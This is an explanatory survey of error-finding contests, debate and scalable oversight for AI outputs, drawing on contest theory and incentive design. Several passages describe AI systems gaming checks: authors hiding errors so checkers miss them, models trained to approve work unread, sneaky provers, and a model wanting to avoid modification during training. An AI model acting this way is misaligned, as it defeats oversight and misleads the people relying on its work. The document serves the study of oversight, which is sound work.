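# Contests, tournaments and debates for finding errors in AI outputs

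## What error-finding contests are and what they are for

In an error-finding contest, people or AI systems compete over the faults in a piece of work, and their rewards depend on how they do relative to each other. Reviewers may compete for a bonus that goes to the best of them. An AI system may earn a reward for exposing a flaw in another system's answer, or two systems may argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which researchers call debate. The same roles recur in these contests. The organiser sets the rules and pays or assigns the rewards. The author, a person or an AI system, produces the work. A checker looks for errors in it, and a judge, who is often also the organiser, decides whether a reported error is real.

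OpenAI provided a large example of the problem in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. About half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Retraction Watch's digest of news about faulty papers, traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI checker built by Liu's group, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Internal review had missed these mistakes, which experts confirmed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

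Suppose a journal pays mathematicians a flat fee for each of the remaining manuscripts they check for soundness. A mathematician who spends two weeks on a manuscript and finds no errors gives the same verdict and collects the same fee as one who approves it without opening the file. Approving the work unread is a form of free-riding, which means saving effort because others will check or because nobody will notice.

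### Why the organiser cannot simply pay for accuracy

Economists call the problem with the flat fee moral hazard, which arises when one party pays another for effort that the payer cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find two times in three, and one who shirks makes it one time in three. Otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner offers the lowest possible wage, which is zero, and expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the $2,000 find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

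The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. For a checker, the matching outcome would be the number of errors left in the manuscript after the check, but the organiser could learn that number only by checking the manuscript again, and better. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) points out that when an honest report takes work and nobody can verify it, the agent has a strong incentive to report an arbitrary answer. Even if the organiser knew the truth, paying for accuracy would not fully solve the problem. If an AI author is right 98% of the time, a checker who approves everything is also right 98% of the time, so the pay mostly rewards the author's skill.

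Peer scoring, one substitute for the truth, rewards a report by how well it predicts other participants' reports. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the original method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who set the payments so that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth. But there can be other equilibria. Checkers who all write "no errors" without reading agree perfectly, and *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists such identical reports among the main obstacles in the field. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore advises against these methods when the organiser can compare reports with the truth directly.

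Contests over errors rely on the fact that confirming a particular error usually takes less work than finding it. Liu gives this as a reason for OSVerify's design, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another classifies each one separately as not real, minor or substantial. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change to software often requires a broad search, while refuting a faulty one usually needs only a few targeted checks. An organiser can therefore pay for each error that somebody points out without knowing how many a proof contains. If a contest ends with no reports, that is evidence that the work is sound only to the extent that the checkers were able to find errors and had a reason to look.

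### Scalable oversight

AI researchers treat error-finding contests as part of a wider problem called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also gives an older definition, which concerns making good use of limited human oversight when training models. The difference matters for contests because extra checkers can relieve a shortage of human time, but more error reports don't help a judge who cannot follow them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual setup in the field, in which a weak but trusted judge wants useful work from a strong but untrusted model, with help from other untrusted models if necessary.

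How far scalable oversight has moved beyond the laboratory depends on how it is defined. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's AI code reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's code and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presents the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, meaning that people's ability to verify code keeps pace with AI's ability to write it. The reviewer is a single checker with no rival, so it is evidence that AI checking is practical but not evidence that contests are practical.

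### Three forms of competition

Checkers can compete to find errors in the same output. The organiser rewards whoever reports the most errors, the most serious one or the earliest, and the output's author has nothing at stake. The judge must decide whether each report describes a real error and whether two reports describe the same one, since that determines who gets the reward. Using several checkers helps because they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test on scientific papers with 100 planted errors (known mistakes inserted on purpose), the best single AI model caught 71 and the weakest system 30, while the general-purpose models together caught 91. The test pooled their reviews and offered no prizes, so it measures the benefit of using several checkers but doesn't show whether competition would make any of them try harder.

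A checker can instead compete with the author. The checker gains by showing a real flaw, and the author gains if the work stands. An AI checker that writes out the faults it finds is called a critic. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related setup, the prover-verifier game, in which a capable model writes solutions and a weaker one must tell the sound ones from the flawed ones. In one training version, a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for flawed solutions. In a debate, each side presents its own case and checks the other's. Both sides have a reason to mislead the judge, who needs either enough competence to see through them or evidence that neither side controls.

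Authors can also compete to have the fewest faults. This is a reverse contest, which rewards whoever produces the least of something harmful. It is the most demanding kind to judge because ranking the entries requires counting the faults in each one. Somebody has to search every entry with equal care, or at least audit a random sample, which is costly. An author can win by working carefully, but also by attempting less or by leaving faults where an auditor is unlikely to look.

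All three forms depend on the judge, and in a few fields a machine can do part of the judging. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, more than any person could have read. It is written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the accompanying paper claims. When OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, a Cambridge-led team showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. The team's leader thinks the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

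Even when little checking is left for people, it may not get done. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calculates that for ten OpenAI proofs a human needs to read only 0.263% of the Lean code, which includes 218 specially defined terms to compare with their standard meanings. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the subject had checked that part. Leaving it unchecked is risky. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. A contest organiser who rewards whatever passes such a checker would also reward these shortcuts.

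Outside mathematics, the judge is usually a person or another AI model. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models peer review as a game between researchers and reviewers, proposes rewarding human reviewers based on independently adjudicated evidence rather than agreement with an AI recommendation, because rewarding agreement would make copying the AI the safest strategy.

### Four quantities

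Most of the theory and many of the experiments use the same few numbers:

- *p*, the chance that an output contains an error.
- *c*, the cost of checking it, in money, hours or computing time. Liu puts OSVerify at one to five hours for a paper or proof.
- *q*, the chance that a check finds the error if there is one.
- *f*, the false alarm rate, meaning the chance that a check reports an error in a sound output.

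Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, relate the first three to one another. Their checker is a person who corrects an AI author's work and chooses how much effort to spend. More effort raises both *c* and *q*, with diminishing returns in *q*. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses the error, so its accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* is 2%, accuracy is 98% with no checking and 99% with a check that catches half the errors.

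A checker's *q* means little without its *f*, because a checker that rejects everything has a perfect *q*. Liu reports results with *f* held to at most 5% on Hard2Verify, a set of 163 invalid and 37 valid mathematical solutions. A single AI model giving one verdict caught 54.4% of the invalid solutions, a vote over 16 of its verdicts caught 69.2%, and OSVerify caught 84.7%. On two other sets, the single model could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every solution. A checker's *q* also depends on how severe the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of three levels of severity in 30 real preprints, and every capable system caught more of the severe ones. Most systems raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean copies.

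Even a low *f* causes trouble when errors are rare. Take 1,000 outputs with *p* at 2%, *q* at 80% and *f* at 5%. The checker flags 16 of the 20 flawed outputs and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so three flags in four are false. Trębacz and colleagues weigh this with a formula for the worth of a reported bug:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If verifying a report and suffering a false alarm each count as a loss of one unit, then at the rates above the reports are worth reading only if a true find saves more than seven units. For this reason, OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower *q* in its deployed reviewer, expecting programmers to bypass one that raised many false alarms.

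### Paying a person and training a model

A human checker weighs the expected bonus against the hours the work would take, and may decline. The bonus doesn't change what the checker wants, so the organiser has to offer it again next time. A reward given to an AI model in training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the change persists after the rewards stop. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that most economic models have no counterpart to this because they take the participants' goals as fixed. It adds that an AI model that knows it is being trained may want to avoid modification, which could change how it plays the game.

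The judge's mistakes therefore have different consequences for people and models. Paying a person for a false report loses the organiser money and may encourage another attempt, while rewarding a model for false reports trains it to write them. The organiser also pays for the computing time a model uses to check work, so a model that approves work without reading it may do so because training rewarded quick approvals as well as careful ones.

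The best balance between *q* and *f* can also depend on how the checks are used. Trębacz and colleagues separate the automated checks that score a model during training from the reviewer that people use. The training checks can be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms, but users have to be able to trust the reviewer.

It is unclear whether theorems about paid workers apply to trained models. Rauba and colleagues argue that they do, because AI agents have information their supervisors lack and have pursued their own goals in simulated tests. This supports treating some models as strategic, but it does not show that training will lead a model to the strategy a theorem identifies as best.

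### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what participants would do if they understood the rules and pursued their own gain. It can rule out whole classes of scheme before anyone pays for a trial, but only under its assumptions, some of which are strong. For example, the checkers in Yin and colleagues' model know *p* exactly and know how their effort determines *q*.

In experiments the researcher knows the right answers, but the organiser of a real scheme does not. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checks AI-written financial briefs that each contain either no defect or one wrong figure inserted by the experimenter, and every answer is checked against company filings. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, with tasks on which a model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ordinary participants work with the model and are scored only at the end,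 by expert judgement or a known answer key. On exam questions and timed reading tests, people who could question an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from four participants per task. Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. A judge can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, and Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies record whether a judge rejected a flawed answer but not whether the judge found the flaw.

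Records of live schemes show who takes part, what it costs and how people behave when the stakes are real, but they are a poor guide to what everyone missed. When OpenAI's reviewer comments on a piece of code, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. That rate is some evidence about false alarms but doesn't measure *q*. Trębacz and colleagues estimated how many bugs the reviewer catches, but only against a list of bugs that people had already confirmed.

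## Contest theory: how prizes and penalties change effort

An organiser who cannot watch checkers work can still choose the prizes they compete for. Economists who study contests calculate how much effort a given set of prizes produces, mostly with workers, firms and inventors in mind.

### The two-player tournament

Lazear and Rosen (1981) set out the standard model of a tournament in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, partly to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skill has not tripled that day. They explain the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone still competing for the job.

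Two players each choose an effort, *e*. A player's score is effort plus luck, and the higher score wins. The organiser pays W₁ to the winner and W₂ to the loser. If the players are checkers, the score might be the number of real errors each one reports. Luck would include which pages contained errors and any mistakes by the judge.

A player wins if the lead in effort outweighs the rival's lead in luck. Each player therefore adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

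marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × rise in the chance of winning per extra unit of effort

Two equally able players choose the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins. The last term then equals the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the players' luck. It measures how likely the two are to have almost the same luck, which is when a little more effort would change the result.

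Suppose that effort e costs e²/40, so the marginal cost is e/20, and that the difference in luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, so its density is 1/20. The condition becomes e/20 = (W₁ − W₂)/20, so effort equals the prize gap. If the winner gets 12 and the loser gets nothing, each player chooses an effort of 12, which costs 3.6, and wins half the time, for an expected net gain of 2.4. If one player stayed at 12 and the other went up to 13, the second would win 55% of the time but net only 2.375. Going down to 11 instead would reduce the chance of winning to 45% and also net 2.375.

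If luck ranges from −20 to 20 instead, the density falls to 1/40 and the same prize produces an effort of only 6. The organiser can make up for this by doubling the prize gap or by reducing the luck, for example by scoring checkers over more manuscripts or hiring a more accurate judge.

Too little luck causes a different problem. In the first example, a prize gap above 20 would call for an effort that costs more than half the gap, and half the gap is all a player can expect to gain by competing. A player would then do better to give up. But if one player gives up, the other can slack off, which makes competing worthwhile again, so the players never settle on fixed efforts. If luck ranges only from −5 to 5, this happens at any gap above 5. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests work only when chance plays a significant part.

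They also assume that the players do not collude, though the players have a reason to. If both players in the first example made no effort, each would still win half the time and would net 6 instead of 2.4.

Lazear and Rosen find that if workers don't mind risk, a tournament and a payment per unit of output can produce the same effort. Paying by rank works better when rank is easier to observe than output. For example, a judge may be able to tell which of two reviews is better without settling how many real errors each lists. Paying by rank also cancels out luck that everyone shares. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* finds that when workers dislike risk, tournaments beat individual contracts if a large enough shock affects everyone alike, and lose if there is no shared shock. An unusually clean batch of manuscripts would be such a shock, since it lowers the number of errors every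 checker finds but need not change their ranking.

When checkers differ in ability, one who expects to lose by a wide margin has little reason to try. Lazear and Rosen show that a handicap can restore efficient competition if the organiser knows the abilities in advance. This might suit a contest between a strong AI model and a weak one, provided that someone has measured the difference in their abilities.

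### Penalties for last place

In the two-player model, effort depends only on the gap between the prizes. A bonus of 12 for the winner and a fine of 12 for the loser therefore produce the same effort. But the fine makes players less willing to take part. Each player expects to lose 6 in fines and 3.6 in effort, so the organiser has to offer each of them at least 9.6 for turning up.

With three players, second and third place get the same payoff under a prize for first, while first and second get the same payoff under a fine for last. The prize and the fine can still be equally effective if the players are identical and luck is as likely to help as to hurt. But luck in finding errors may well be lopsided, with most checkers finding few errors and a few finding many by chance.

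Suppose three checkers make the same effort, but each one's score also depends on luck, which adds an amount drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If one of them adds a tenth of a unit of effort, the chance of coming first rises from 33.3% to 36.8%, while the chance of coming last falls from 33.3% to 27.3%. A fine for coming last therefore gives nearly twice the incentive of an equal prize for coming first, because a lucky find often decides first place by a wide margin, while the margin for last place is usually smaller.

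Differences in ability matter too. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, in *Carrots and Sticks*, link the best mix of prizes and punishments to how ability is distributed among the contestants. They find conditions under which punishing the bottom draws out more effort than rewarding the top, even when punishing is costly:

- Punishing the worst performer is best if the distribution function of ability is convex, meaning that high abilities are more common than low ones. Able contestants then cannot count on somebody weaker to take last place, so nearly everyone has a reason to work.
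- If the organiser can only punish, it should punish just the lowest performer when the distribution has an increasing hazard rate. The hazard rate compares the number of contestants at a given ability with the number who have at least that ability.
- If punishing costs nothing, the organiser may want to punish several contestants, but fewer of them the more convex the distribution is.

By this reasoning, a penalty for last place suits a panel of screened experts better than an open competition with many weak entrants. Moldovanu and colleagues also note that punishments can help keep low-ability participants out.

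An organiser can't take more from contestants than they have. *Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* derives the best contest under this limit. Everyone pays an entry fee equal to the most they can lose, and the fees go towards a larger prize for the best performer who meets a minimum standard. If nobody meets it, everyone receives something. When contestants can lose enough, effort rises with the amount at stake. A laboratory experiment supported the predictions.

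An AI model in training has no such limit, because the developer can assign it any negative score. It also normally cannot decline to take part. This removes the main practical difference between a two-player prize and a two-player fine, at least for a model that only responds to its score.

### Reverse contests

In the contests described so far, the organiser wants more effort. *Reverse Contests* (Sela, 2020) models the opposite case, in which two firms' production causes pollution and a regulator wants them to produce less. Each firm earns α for every unit it produces, up to a limit *d*. In reverse contest A the regulator fines the firm that produced more, and in reverse contest B it pays a prize to the firm that produced less.

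Each firm has to choose its output unpredictably, because if it settled on a fixed output, its rival would produce slightly less and escape the fine or take the prize. With a fine of *P*, each firm picks an output at random between d − P/α and d, and their total output averages 2d − P/α. If α is 1, the limit d is 10 and the fine is 4, each firm produces between 6 and 10, and their total output averages 16 instead of the 20 they would produce without a fine.

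With a prize of *V*, each firm sometimes produces nothing and otherwise picks an output up to the limit. Total output averages αd²/V. With the same firms and a prize of 20, each firm produces nothing half the time, and total output averages 5.

The choice of contest depends on αd, the most a firm can earn from production. If αd exceeds the fine P, both firms expect a profit of αd − P and stay in business, so the regulator can use contest A. If αd is smaller than P, the firms would rather leave, so the regulator should use contest B with a prize larger than αd. Contest A therefore removes less than half of the damage, while contest B removes more than half but requires this larger prize. If the firms had to take part, a fine and a prize of equal size would have the same effect on their behavior.

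That equivalence also no longer holds when there is a third firm. Sela's formulas imply that in the example above, average output per firm falls from 8 to about 7.3 under the fine but rises from 2.5 to about 4.7 under the prize. Under the fine, only the largest output among a firm's rivals affects its decision. The distribution of that largest output must stay the same for the firm to remain willing to randomise, so each rival must produce less when there are more of them. Under the prize, the smallest rival output matters instead, so each firm must produce more to keep its distribution the same.

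Punishing one firm more severely can increase total production. Suppose the fine rises to 8 for one firm and stays at 4 for the other. The first firm behaves as before, but the second now produces at its limit half the time, and average total production rises from 16 to 17. Both firms still expect a profit of 6. The published version, *Reverse contests (2021)*, highlights that unequal stakes need not lead to unequal payoffs.

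### Ranking AI authors by their errors

Sela does not discuss AI, but the model can be applied to it. Suppose several AI authors write proofs, and the organiser ranks them by the number of errors that checkers find. Carelessness plays the role of production in Sela's model, since it saves each author effort and causes errors, up to some limit. If an author gains more from carelessness than the organiser can take away, the organiser should penalise the author with the most errors. If an author gains little from carelessness, a prize for the author with the fewest errors would reduce errors more than a penalty would. With three or more authors, a single penalty is also more robust than a single prize.

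The weak point is measurement. Sela's regulator observes all the damage and is happy for firms to produce less. An organiser of AI authors sees only the errors that checkers find, and usually wants the work done. Take an author that writes 100 proofs, of which 2% contain an error, and checkers who catch 80% of the errors. The author can halve its expected number of found errors in three ways:

| What the author does | Proofs written | Errors made | Errors found | Errors missed |
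|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Halves its error rate | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Writes half as many proofs | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Makes errors half as easy to catch | 100 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

All three improve the author's expected rank equally, so an author that cares only about rank will choose whichever takes the least effort. If hiding errors takes the least effort, the organiser ends up with three times as many undetected errors as before, while the ranking appears to show improvement. A larger penalty doesn't help by itself, since it raises the reward for hiding errors as much as the reward for avoiding them.

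Attempting less is easier to prevent than hiding errors, because the organiser can assign every author the same proofs and count a missing proof as an error. To discourage hiding, the organiser needs a check that authors cannot anticipate, such as having better checkers audit a random sample, with a heavy penalty for errors that the ordinary checkers missed. This also fails if the auditors miss the same kinds of errors as the ordinary checkers.

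Rare errors also make the ranking noisy. Suppose one author honestly halves its error rate and its rival changes nothing, leaving them with an expected 0.8 and 1.6 found errors. If errors occur independently, the more careful author wins only about 56% of the time, ties about 25% and loses about 19%. As in the two-player tournament, this noise weakens the incentive to be careful unless the organiser compares authors over many more proofs.

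### Prizes for errors that may not exist

When a checker searches a proof for errors and finds none, the proof is more likely to be sound, which discourages further searching. Hearing that others have also found none is even more discouraging. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study this problem for inventions that may be impossible. They ask how an organiser with a fixed prize can maximise the chance that somebody succeeds, when only the first success has any value.

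The organiser can give the whole prize to the first contestant who succeeds, or divide it equally among all who succeed by the deadline. It can also announce each success at once or keep successes secret until the end. The obvious design is a winner-takes-all contest in which successes are announced, since sharing the prize makes success worth less and secrecy makes contestants worry that somebody has already won.

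Their two-period example shows why this can be wrong. Put in terms of errors, suppose a proof has a 50% chance of containing one error and two checkers can each search it twice. A search costs $9 and finds the error, if there is one, 60% of the time. The prize is $100. Both checkers search in the first round, and the table gives what a second search is worth to a checker who has found nothing and has heard of no success, if the rival also keeps looking:

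| | Finds announced at once | Finds kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all | $5.79 | $4.80 |
| All finders share equally | $5.79 | $9.94 |

A second search is worthwhile for a checker only if the organiser keeps finds secret and shares the prize among everyone who finds the error. If the organiser announces finds, a checker who hears nothing learns that the rival failed too, and the chance that an error exists drops to about 14%. Secrecy keeps the checker from learning this, but it doesn't help if the first finder takes the whole prize. A second search can then win only if the rival found nothing, and in that case the error probably doesn't exist. With sharing, the search can also earn part of the prize if the rival succeeded, in which case the error certainly exists. In this example, switching from the obvious design to secret sharing raises the chance of finding an existing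 error from 84% to about 97%.

In the full model of Halac and colleagues, time is continuous. Let λ be the rate at which a searching contestant succeeds if success is possible, *w* the prize, *c* the cost of searching per unit of time and *N* the number of contestants. If λw/2 < c, a contestant who knew that one rival had succeeded would stop, and the announced winner-takes-all contest is best. If λw/N > c, a contestant would continue even if they knew that every rival had succeeded, and it is best to share the prize and keep successes secret. In between, the organiser should share the prize and announce when a certain number of contestants have succeeded. Halac and colleagues prove this for prize rules that never pay an earlier success less than a later one.

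Under secret sharing, someone who succeeds might want to tell the others to discourage them. When λw/N > c, this would make them search harder instead, because they would learn that success is possible. In an article from Columbia Business School, Halac also recommends a contest that starts as an announced winner-takes-all and switches to secret sharing at a set time. The less likely success is, the earlier the switch should come.

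The results apply better to a contest to find one decisive flaw in a proof than to a search for every small mistake, because the organiser in the model gains nothing from a second success. They also require the organiser to keep quiet about a flaw it knows of, which may be unacceptable if people are relying on the proof.

Inviting more checkers, another obvious remedy, can lower the chance that anyone finds an error. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model people who each know their own cost of searching and decide once whether to search. Only those with costs below a threshold take part. Each new invitation adds a possible searcher but lowers everyone's chance of winning, so the threshold falls. In one example, where most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, the chance that someone succeeds drops from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four, then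 starts to rise again.

Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find an error. In another example, people's search costs range from a quarter of the prize to one and a quarter times the prize, and each search succeeds half the time. Inviting 10 people gives a 48% chance that someone finds the error, and inviting 2,000 gives 79%. No number of invitations raises the chance above about 80%, because only about three people can be expected to search, however large the crowd. The limit disappears if some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching for its own sake.

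These examples assume that the object exists. In an extension where it may not, people multiply the prize by the number of objects they expect there to be. A $100 prize for an error that has a 20% chance of existing therefore attracts the same people as a $20 prize for an error that certainly exists.

*Crowdsearch* finds that, for a fixed total, a single prize gives the best chance of finding the object. The case for sharing doesn't apply here because people in this model search only once and never learn from each other's failures, so secrecy isn't needed to keep them from becoming pessimistic. A single prize can still be more than the organiser needs to pay. For example, with two people searching, an organiser who values the object at 2 and has a budget of 1 does better to offer 0.75 to one finder and 0.25 to a second, if there is one.

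A single prize also deters people who know somebody else is likely to do better. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2014) models contestants who know the quality of their entry and decide only whether to submit it. If entering takes everyone the same effort, several equal prizes work best. A single prize may likewise deter checkers who know their own skill, especially if a well-known expert or a leading AI model has entered.

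An organiser can also plant errors so that there is something to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose inserting artificial bugs into software before inviting outsiders to look for real ones. A searcher then has a chance of a reward even if the software is sound. They show that one artificial bug is enough to achieve the gains from this method, which are greatest when the organiser values real bugs highly or cannot afford a large enough bounty. Planted errors would likewise give people checking a proof a chance of a reward even if the proof is sound. However, if checkers can recognise the planted error, they may look only for that kind of error.

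### Unequal prizes and gaming the score

Authors can game a score by hiding errors, and checkers can game one by padding their reports with trivial faults that a judge will accept. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model a contest in which two kinds of effort raise the score. The organiser wants creative effort, which achieves more when the contestant is skilled. Mechanistic effort is routine work that anyone can do, such as trying many settings of a program by brute force, and AI makes it more productive.

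Competition leads less skilled contestants to put more effort into routine work than they would on their own, but it does not have this effect on the most skilled. More unequal prizes reduce the problem in this model because they draw more creative effort from everyone. As AI improves, routine work can crowd out creative effort entirely, and it is then impossible to tell from the scores who is skilled.

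The advice to make prizes more unequal depends on how easily contestants can keep gaming the score. In the first tournament example, suppose a checker can add padding as well as honest effort, at the same cost for each. The amount of each then equals the prize gap, so raising the gap from 4 to 8 doubles both. But if a report has room for only 5 units of padding, the larger gap produces 8 units of honest effort and 5 of padding, and the honest share rises from a half to about 62%. Checkers probably run out of trivial faults to report in a manuscript, but an AI author may not run out of ways to hide errors, in which case a larger prize gap would lead to more concealment.

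Qiu and colleagues compared their model with nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, all written before ChatGPT. They used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in each script, and people and other models checked the counts. Stronger contestants made about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones but about the same routine effort, and scored about 4% higher. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but it doesn't show how either group would respond to more unequal prizes, because the comparison is between contestants of different skill.

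## Free-riding in theory: rare errors and shared rewards

A checker who is offered a bounty *B* for finding an error weighs the chance of earning it against the cost of looking. With *p* the chance of an error, *q* the chance that a check finds it and *c* the cost of the check, checking pays only if

p × q × B > c

If a check costs 8 and always succeeds, the bounty has to exceed 80 when one output in ten contains an error, 800 when one in a hundred does, and 8,000 when one in a thousand does. The required bounty grows without limit as errors become rarer.

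Larger bounties need not raise the organiser's average costs, because the organiser pays them less often. A bounty of 8,000 paid once per thousand outputs still costs 8 per output. But the checker's pay now depends more on luck, and they may check hundreds of outputs without earning anything. A bounty that large also gives an author and a checker a reason to plant an error and split the money.

### Paying for accurate outputs

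Paying for accuracy is much more expensive. Suppose a checker corrects an AI author's work and earns a fixed sum for each output that ends up right. If one output in ten has an error, checking raises the chance of payment from 90% to 100%, so the sum has to be at least 80 to cover a checking cost of 8. The organiser pays that sum for every correct output, including those the AI got right by itself, and so spends 80 per output for work that costs 8. If one output in a hundred has an error, the organiser spends 800.

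Yin and colleagues call this problem incentive collapse and prove that it is general. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. They prove a much weaker bound for all other rules that depend only on which outputs are correct and never pay less for more correct outputs, including bonuses for passing spot checks and for agreeing with other checkers. Under these rules, the expected payment needed for checkers who don't mind risk grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

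The proof of the logarithmic result requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An organiser that knows the rate can do better by judging work in batches. If the rate is one error in a hundred, it could pay 1,300 when all 100 outputs in a batch are right, and nothing otherwise. A checker who checks everything nets 500, while one who checks nothing averages 476, because 37% of batches have no errors to begin with. This costs the organiser 13 per output instead of 800. However, the organiser has to find out whether all 100 outputs are right, which is what it hired the checker to do.

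### Sharing a bounty

Adding checkers can make matters worse. The example below is an original, unpublished calculation that uses a formula for shared rewards. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) derives the formula for people who check transaction records on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator.

Errors occur in 10% of items, a check costs 8 and always succeeds, and everyone who finds an error gets an equal share of a bounty of 100. A lone checker expects to earn 10 from each check and therefore always checks. If two checkers both did so, each would earn only 5 on average and lose money. If neither did, either could gain by starting. Identical checkers who can't coordinate therefore each check some of the time. When each of *n* checkers checks with probability α, a check earns on average

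p × B × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / (nα)

In equilibrium this equals the cost of 8, which gives the following results:

| Number of checkers | Chance that each one checks | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 22% | 52% |
| 10 | 5% | 41% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 37% |

With two checkers, there is also an unequal equilibrium in which one always checks and the other never does. The active checker nets 2 per item, and the idle one would lose 3 by joining in. Every error is caught, so the organiser would do well to assign each item to one checker. In an open contest, however, nobody knows who else is working, and the checkers have no obvious way to agree on who should check.

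Alternatively, the organiser can raise the bounty to 160. If both checkers always check, each earns half the bounty 10% of the time, which just covers the cost of a check. In this example the extra money is wasted because the second check never finds anything new. If each check caught only 60% of errors, and the two checkers' misses were independent, a second check would raise the share caught to 84%. The bounty needed to keep both checking would then be about 190, compared with 133 for a lone checker.

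### The verifier's dilemma

In these examples errors are accidents, and their rate stays the same whatever the checkers do. But an author may also cheat on purpose, and cheat less when checkers are alert. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe the resulting "verifier's dilemma" in *It Takes Two* and credit it to Luu and colleagues. If a scheme deters all cheating and checking takes effort, a checker does best to approve everything without looking. Once checkers do that, nothing deters authors from cheating.

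Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the author and the checkers are all honest with certainty. The proof assumes that checkers report only pass or fail, that honest work always passes, and that checking is costly. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies the argument to checking whether somebody trained an AI model as claimed and concludes that no bounded reward for catching cheats is enough.

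There can still be an equilibrium in which authors sometimes cheat and checkers sometimes check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's basic model, the author puts down a deposit, which goes to the checker if the checker catches the author cheating. Suppose a check costs 8, the deposit is 100 and the author gains 300 from undetected cheating. In equilibrium, the author cheats 8% of the time, so the expected reward for checking equals its cost. The checker checks 75% of the time, so the author can expect only to break even by cheating. A quarter of the cheating therefore goes undetected, which amounts to 2% of all outputs.

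Doubling the deposit to 200 halves cheating to 4%. But the checker now looks only 60% of the time, even though the reward for catching cheating has doubled, because less checking is enough to deter the author. Undetected cheating therefore falls only to 1.6%. A larger deposit can even increase it if the checker also loses when cheating succeeds. If undetected cheating costs the checker 75, Mamageishvili and Felten's formula implies that raising the deposit from 50 to 150 increases undetected cheating from about 0.9% to 1.2%.

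*opML* (2024), a design for checking machine-learning results on a blockchain, points out that an author who cheats slightly less often than the break-even rate never gets caught, because no rational checker looks. In the example with a deposit of 100, such an author could cheat 7% of the time.

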